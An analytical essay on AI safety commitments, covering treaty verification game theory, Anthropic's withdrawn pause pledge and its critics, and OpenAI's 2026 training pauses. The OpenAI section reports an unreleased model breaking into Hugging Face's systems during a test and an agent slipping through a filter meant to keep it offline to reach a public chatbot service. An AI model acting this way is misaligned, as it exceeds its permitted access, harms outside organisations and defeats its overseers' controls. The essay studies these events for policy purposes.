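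In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so verification could be far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman concede that no realistic commitment could change a state's incentives when its survival is at stake, so instead of penalties they rely on verification to reassure each side that the other is holding back.

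The conclusion depends heavily on how bad winning would be. If a state that raced alone got 12 instead of 2, cheating would be its best choice whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which much more trust is needed. The United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were over 90 per cent confident of China's restraint. The case leaves out the dangers of war and of tyranny at home, which would make racing less attractive. But leaders would have to believe in those dangers, and many politicians who want to win the race evidently expect victory to be safe. Katzke and Futerman also assume that a superintelligence project would be too big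 to hide, and they accept that cheaper or more widely distributed training would weaken their case.

Another approach is to reduce the gain from each breach. If the gain in the worked case fell from 10 to 2, the promise would just hold even at δ = 0.5. Hardware might help. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their licence, or that can't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. A state that expelled the inspectors would then have little time to build a lead. Such chips might also reveal less to foreign inspectors. According to research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that Katzke and Futerman cite, arms control is rare mainly because monitoring close enough to reassure one side tends to expose the other side's secrets.

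This reply assumes that a government with its own engineers and the chips in its possession could not disable the controls. Many existing chips lack such controls, and Koopmanschap and Barten say it is an open question whether monitoring from outside the chip could cover every case. Somebody would also have to issue the licences, and a state might reasonably fear that a rival would use them to shut down the state's economy.

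*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that great powers could also expand at the same pace, with each retaliating if the other grew too fast. This resembles Schelling's idea of paying in small instalments. The arrangement works only if no single step can be decisive, and the paper acknowledges that a state might secretly build up what it needed to break away.

The same paper considers using AI to enforce agreements. A state could make its threat to retaliate believable by handing its response to an AI system designed to retaliate even when doing so no longer served any purpose. Two states could also build a joint AI-run military force bound to uphold their treaty. An AI model that both sides trusted could arbitrate private deals. The paper leans towards optimism about enforcing a deal between great powers, but it accepts that leaders might find these devices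 too strange and untested to rely on. Each side would also need to know how the other's system would behave. If people could reliably predict the behavior of a powerful AI, one of the main reasons for wanting a treaty would be much weaker. AI enforcement is therefore likely to become trustworthy only after the most dangerous period has passed.

Finally, negotiators can treat the irreversibility of some breaches as a reason for restraint beforehand. When no later penalty can deter a breach, they have to make it impossible, or at least slow enough for others to stop it. For example, they could set limits well below the dangerous level and keep chips where inspectors can turn them off. This assumes that governments agree roughly where the danger begins and act before anyone gets there. It also assumes that they fear the technology more than they fear each other, since a government that mainly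 fears losing an irreversible race has just as strong a reason to speed up.

### What governments have signed so far

Existing declarations contain almost none of this machinery. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 commits AI developers to have ways of shutting down their models and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) points out that it sets no common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries as signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, including Britain and Japan. The later text also adds "verification" to a list of urgent priorities but does not say who would verify what.

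The United States and China have agreed on less. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The channel could prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit what either country may build. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. That same week, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

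## Whether flexibility reduces risk better than binding promises

An enforceable promise might still be a bad one, because whoever made it may have misjudged what would be dangerous or what would help. Karnofsky makes this argument about Anthropic's old promise to pause. He led the policy rewrite that removed it in February 2026, after pushing for the change for about a year. In 2023 he had helped develop the idea of such policies with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

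1. Nobody can yet write good, detailed rules for AI systems that are several years away.
2. A wrong rule draws safety staff away from more useful work.
3. If a rule demands something drastic once a model reaches a certain capability, the company comes under pressure to deny that the model has reached it.
4. A company that pauses alone achieves little, because its rivals carry on.
5. So a company reduces risk more by publishing ambitious but achievable goals, and regular reports on how dangerous its models are, than by binding itself to pause.

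Karnofsky hoped these policies would push companies to build safeguards and give governments tested practices to turn into law. He says he never counted on them to bring about a long voluntary pause.

### The evidence from inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's main success story concerns jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's old policy required strong defences against people who wanted Claude's help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers, programs that screen requests and the model's answers. Other teams then had to fit these into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with complaints about false alarms and decide which customers deserved exemptions. Many people on these teams had other priorities, and some doubted that the danger was real. He believes that the company would not have achieved such strong defences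 without a written goal that everyone knew its leaders supported.

Preparation for the next safety level went badly. Staff generally understood that the level would require protecting Anthropic's models from government-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought they might need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible".

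Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the next threshold, because crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable judgements.

The thresholds have proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company switched on its stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

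The jailbreak story supports Karnofsky's preference for achievable goals, but it fits less well with his conclusion, because the success came under a policy that made safeguards a condition of releasing models. He thinks most of the pressure came from the public goal and little from the threat of a pause. He compares the new approach to a runner who goes faster when chasing a personal best than when chasing a world record. His view is plausible, but Anthropic has not yet achieved anything comparable without that threat, and Karnofsky calls it an open question whether the new goals will work as well.

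### Why it can pay to wait

The economists Haubrich and Ritter (1992) study a similar problem in *Commitment as Irreversible Investment*, where they compare adopting a rule to making an irreversible investment. In their example, a regulator must decide whether to rescue failing banks. In a good year, refusing is worth 6.2 and rescuing is worth 4.2. In a bad year, refusing causes a panic and is worth 0, while rescuing is still worth 4.2. This year is good, and next year is equally likely to be good or bad.

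The regulator's best policy here is to rescue this year and decide afresh next year, which gives an expected total of 4.2 + ½(6.2 + 4.2) = 9.4. Committing now to refuse in both years gives 6.2 + ½(6.2 + 0) = 9.3, and always rescuing gives 8.4. Waiting is slightly better than committing to refuse because it keeps the choice open, a benefit economists call option value.

Option value depends on how badly the rule could turn out. If refusing in a good second year became much more valuable, the comparison between waiting and committing would not change, because a regulator who had waited could still refuse then. A regulator who could write a rule that gave the right answer in every situation would gain nothing by waiting. Karnofsky's first two premises are, in effect, that AI companies are far from being able to write such a rule.

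The theory gives less support to dropping an existing rule. In *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, Haubrich and Ritter (1995) model a government that suffers a loss if it abandons a rule and another if it later restores it. Uncertainty is then a reason to hesitate before abandoning a rule as well as before adopting one. So option value is a better argument against making the pause promise in 2023 than for withdrawing it in 2026. By then, Anthropic had already borne much of the burden of making the promise and would find it harder to convince people of a new one. To justify the withdrawal, Karnofsky needs his stronger claim that the promise was a bad one.

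Haubrich and Ritter also assume that the policymaker wants what is best for society and will still be willing to adopt the rule later. An AI company may find the rule even less attractive by then, because its models will be worth more. Waiting is also much more dangerous if the harm in the meantime is irreversible.

An illustrative example shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that a safety rule fits the future with probability p. It gains 6 if it fits, and costs the company 4 in wasted effort and delay if it doesn't. Committing pays on average if

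6p − 4(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must exceed 0.4. Now suppose that the company could wait a year, find out whether the rule fits and adopt it only if it does, but that the delay would reduce the gain from 6 to 4. Waiting is then worth 4p, and committing at once is better only if p exceeds about 0.67. If there is only an even chance that the company will really adopt a good rule next year, waiting is worth 2p and the bar falls to 0.5. A company that asks for time to learn is therefore more persuasive if it can show that it will act on what it learns.

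An escape clause can also make it easier to commit. If the company can leave the rule by accepting a penalty of 3.5, it loses 3.5 under a bad rule instead of 4. Committing now is then worthwhile if 6p − 3.5(1 − p) > 0, so p must exceed about 0.37 rather than 0.4. But the company can also use the clause to leave a good rule, and it will do so if breaking that rule is worth more than 3.5 to it, perhaps because it could then release a model before a rival.

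A clause with a penalty of only 1 would lower the bar to about 0.14, but the company would then break a good rule whenever it gained more than 1 by doing so. No company would accept a penalty above 4 to leave a bad rule, since the loss from staying is only 4. So if breaking a good rule gains the company more than 4, no single penalty can both hold it to good rules and release it from bad ones. Karnofsky mostly argues from how often rules will be wrong and how much harm they will then do, whereas his critics worry more about the temptation to break good ones.

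### Where the critics disagree

Chris Painter of METR doubts that a company can do without fixed thresholds, even if they are hard to write well. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he told TIME that he liked the new emphasis on reporting risks openly but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger might rise slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm. Even a badly placed threshold forces a company to stop and explain itself. Karnofsky could reply that Anthropic's biological threshold caused little alarm outside the company when it triggered the stronger safeguards.

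Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, objects to the fourth premise. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he argues that the purpose of a commitment is to let people rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. Competitors who refuse to slow down are an obvious example, and anyone could have foreseen them in 2023. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replies that the early policy was very unclear about what counted as a commitment. He accepts that the company and its staff deserved criticism for making it sound firmer than it was.

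Ó hÉigeartaigh's point doesn't show that keeping the promise would have done any good, but Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, give a reason to think it might have. They argue that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted others to act. They expect much less reaction to a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway. Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate a company that paused alone would look deluded, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a lone pause might be right in some circumstances but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance.

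Williams and Freund regret that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and think this makes the company more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. But they had already thought it unlikely to pause. They saw three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. The second would tempt the company to argue that its own models added little risk. They prefer the third, because candour is better than a promise the company won't keep. This is a good reason to abandon an empty promise, but Anthropic could also have replaced it with a narrower one that was harder to escape.

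Mowshowitz disputes the conclusion that public goals can replace commitments. Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening of a policy as dishonourable, and wants them to judge each change on its merits. Mowshowitz answers that people's anger at such changes was what enforced the commitments. Karnofsky's own approach depends on similar pressure, because he expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to keep staff working towards the published goals. He therefore needs people to object when the company misses a goal but not when it changes one for good reasons. Outsiders will often struggle to tell the difference, since a company that is about to miss a goal can change it first.

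Mowshowitz nevertheless thanks Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who thinks it was right to abandon an unworkable policy and people should still hold it accountable for doing so. Those two views are compatible. Penalizing even a justified breach works like attaching a penalty to an escape clause, because it lets a company leave a bad rule while discouraging it from leaving a good one.

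### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's recent behaviour is some evidence of what a company will do when nobody can force it to stop. Over the summer, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

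OpenAI separately slowed work on another model, Astra. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in early August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let other work continue.

A written rule did cover Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. But the rule required less than it seemed to, because OpenAI decided for itself which safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached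 the Critical level. On 18 August, 11 days after announcing that Astra might have reached that level, it was still planning the update.

The two-week pause had a weaker basis in the rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links it to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part. The framework's main provisions don't require a pause after such an incident. They require OpenAI to check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds that a safeguard isn't working as expected.

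The September pause was also largely voluntary. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot service. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's safety argument for the work had assumed that the model could not reach the internet.

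The framework requires adequate safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI could hardly have continued without changes. But no published rule set how much work it had to stop or for how long. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI set this condition itself and judged whether it was met. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

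Like Anthropic's pause in November, these pauses show that a company will sometimes accept delay when nobody forces it to. OpenAI said that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The pauses also give some support to the case for flexibility. OpenAI had built its thresholds around what models could do, but the immediate problem in September was a hole in a filter, and managers who could respond to events stopped more work than the rules clearly required.

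But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and each time OpenAI had a good idea of what it needed to fix. A model that breaks into other companies' computers also exposes its developer to lawsuits and new regulation, so OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop. A promise to pause matters most when the safeguards may be years away and the model would be very profitable. The events of August and September don't show what OpenAI would do in that situation.

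OpenAI's August pause also failed to get its main rival, Anthropic, to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause. That fits Karnofsky's fourth premise. By late September the heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown, though the incidents probably contributed more to this than the pause did.

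Astra's case suggests that Painter is right about some thresholds. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding in 25 days, because Astra found unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks. Testers can see whether an attack works, whereas they may need a long laboratory trial to learn whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A fixed threshold is therefore more useful for hacking than for biology. OpenAI also announced that Astra might be Critical even though doing so was bad for the company, which seems to count against the third premise. But OpenAI could meet the requirement within weeks, and Karnofsky worried about requirements that a company might not be able to meet for years.

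### Between a fixed rule and a free hand

Several designs would keep some of the force of a promise while allowing for mistakes. The simplest is an escape clause that carries some penalty for whoever uses it. Haubrich and Ritter point out that governments can bind themselves loosely with an ordinary law or tightly with a constitutional amendment. They also cite New Zealand's 1989 central bank law, which requires the bank to keep prices stable but lets the Treasury override that requirement.

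An AI company could agree to forfeit money if it weakened a rule, or give an outside body a veto over changes. A fixed sum would soon become too small to deter the company as models grew more valuable. A veto would adapt better, provided its holders did not share in the company's profits. Most existing escape clauses require little more than an awkward announcement, so the rules that contain them probably restrain a company only when it has little to gain from weakening them.

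A company could also make its promise depend on what its rivals do, which would reduce the disadvantage of acting alone. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and it can adopt them at a similar cost. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and could relax them if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If every company took the newer approach, each could keep its promise while waiting for another to move first.

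Such promises also require companies to know what their rivals are doing. Karnofsky warns that it is very hard to find out how well a competitor protects its models, or even what its unreleased models can do. The gold standard, under which governments promised to exchange their currency for gold, shows what a workable condition might look like. Governments suspended it during wars and financial panics, which everyone could see. After the Civil War, an 1875 law committed the United States to return to gold by 1879. For AI, a rival's public release of a dangerous model would be about as easy to see as a war or a panic.

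A third possibility is to fix the procedure and leave the thresholds open to revision. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August. If its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. The rule didn't require anyone to predict years in advance what a dangerous model would look like, and it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, so they don't have to argue for it. A company could apply the same principle to slower decisions by setting dates for tests and treating an inconclusive result as a failure. An independent party would need to judge the results, or the pressure that Karnofsky describes would return. Williams and Freund suggest other promises that don't depend on forecasting and would put little burden on a company, such as minimum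 staffing for safety goals and board approval before the release of very capable models.

Zhu's proposed duty to list every change would restrict companies least. Karnofsky provides some evidence that a duty to explain can influence decisions. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, staff considering changes often pointed out that they would have to justify them in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that would increase risk while leaving the company some flexibility. A duty to explain would probably do much less to stop a company whose leaders had already decided a change was worth the criticism.
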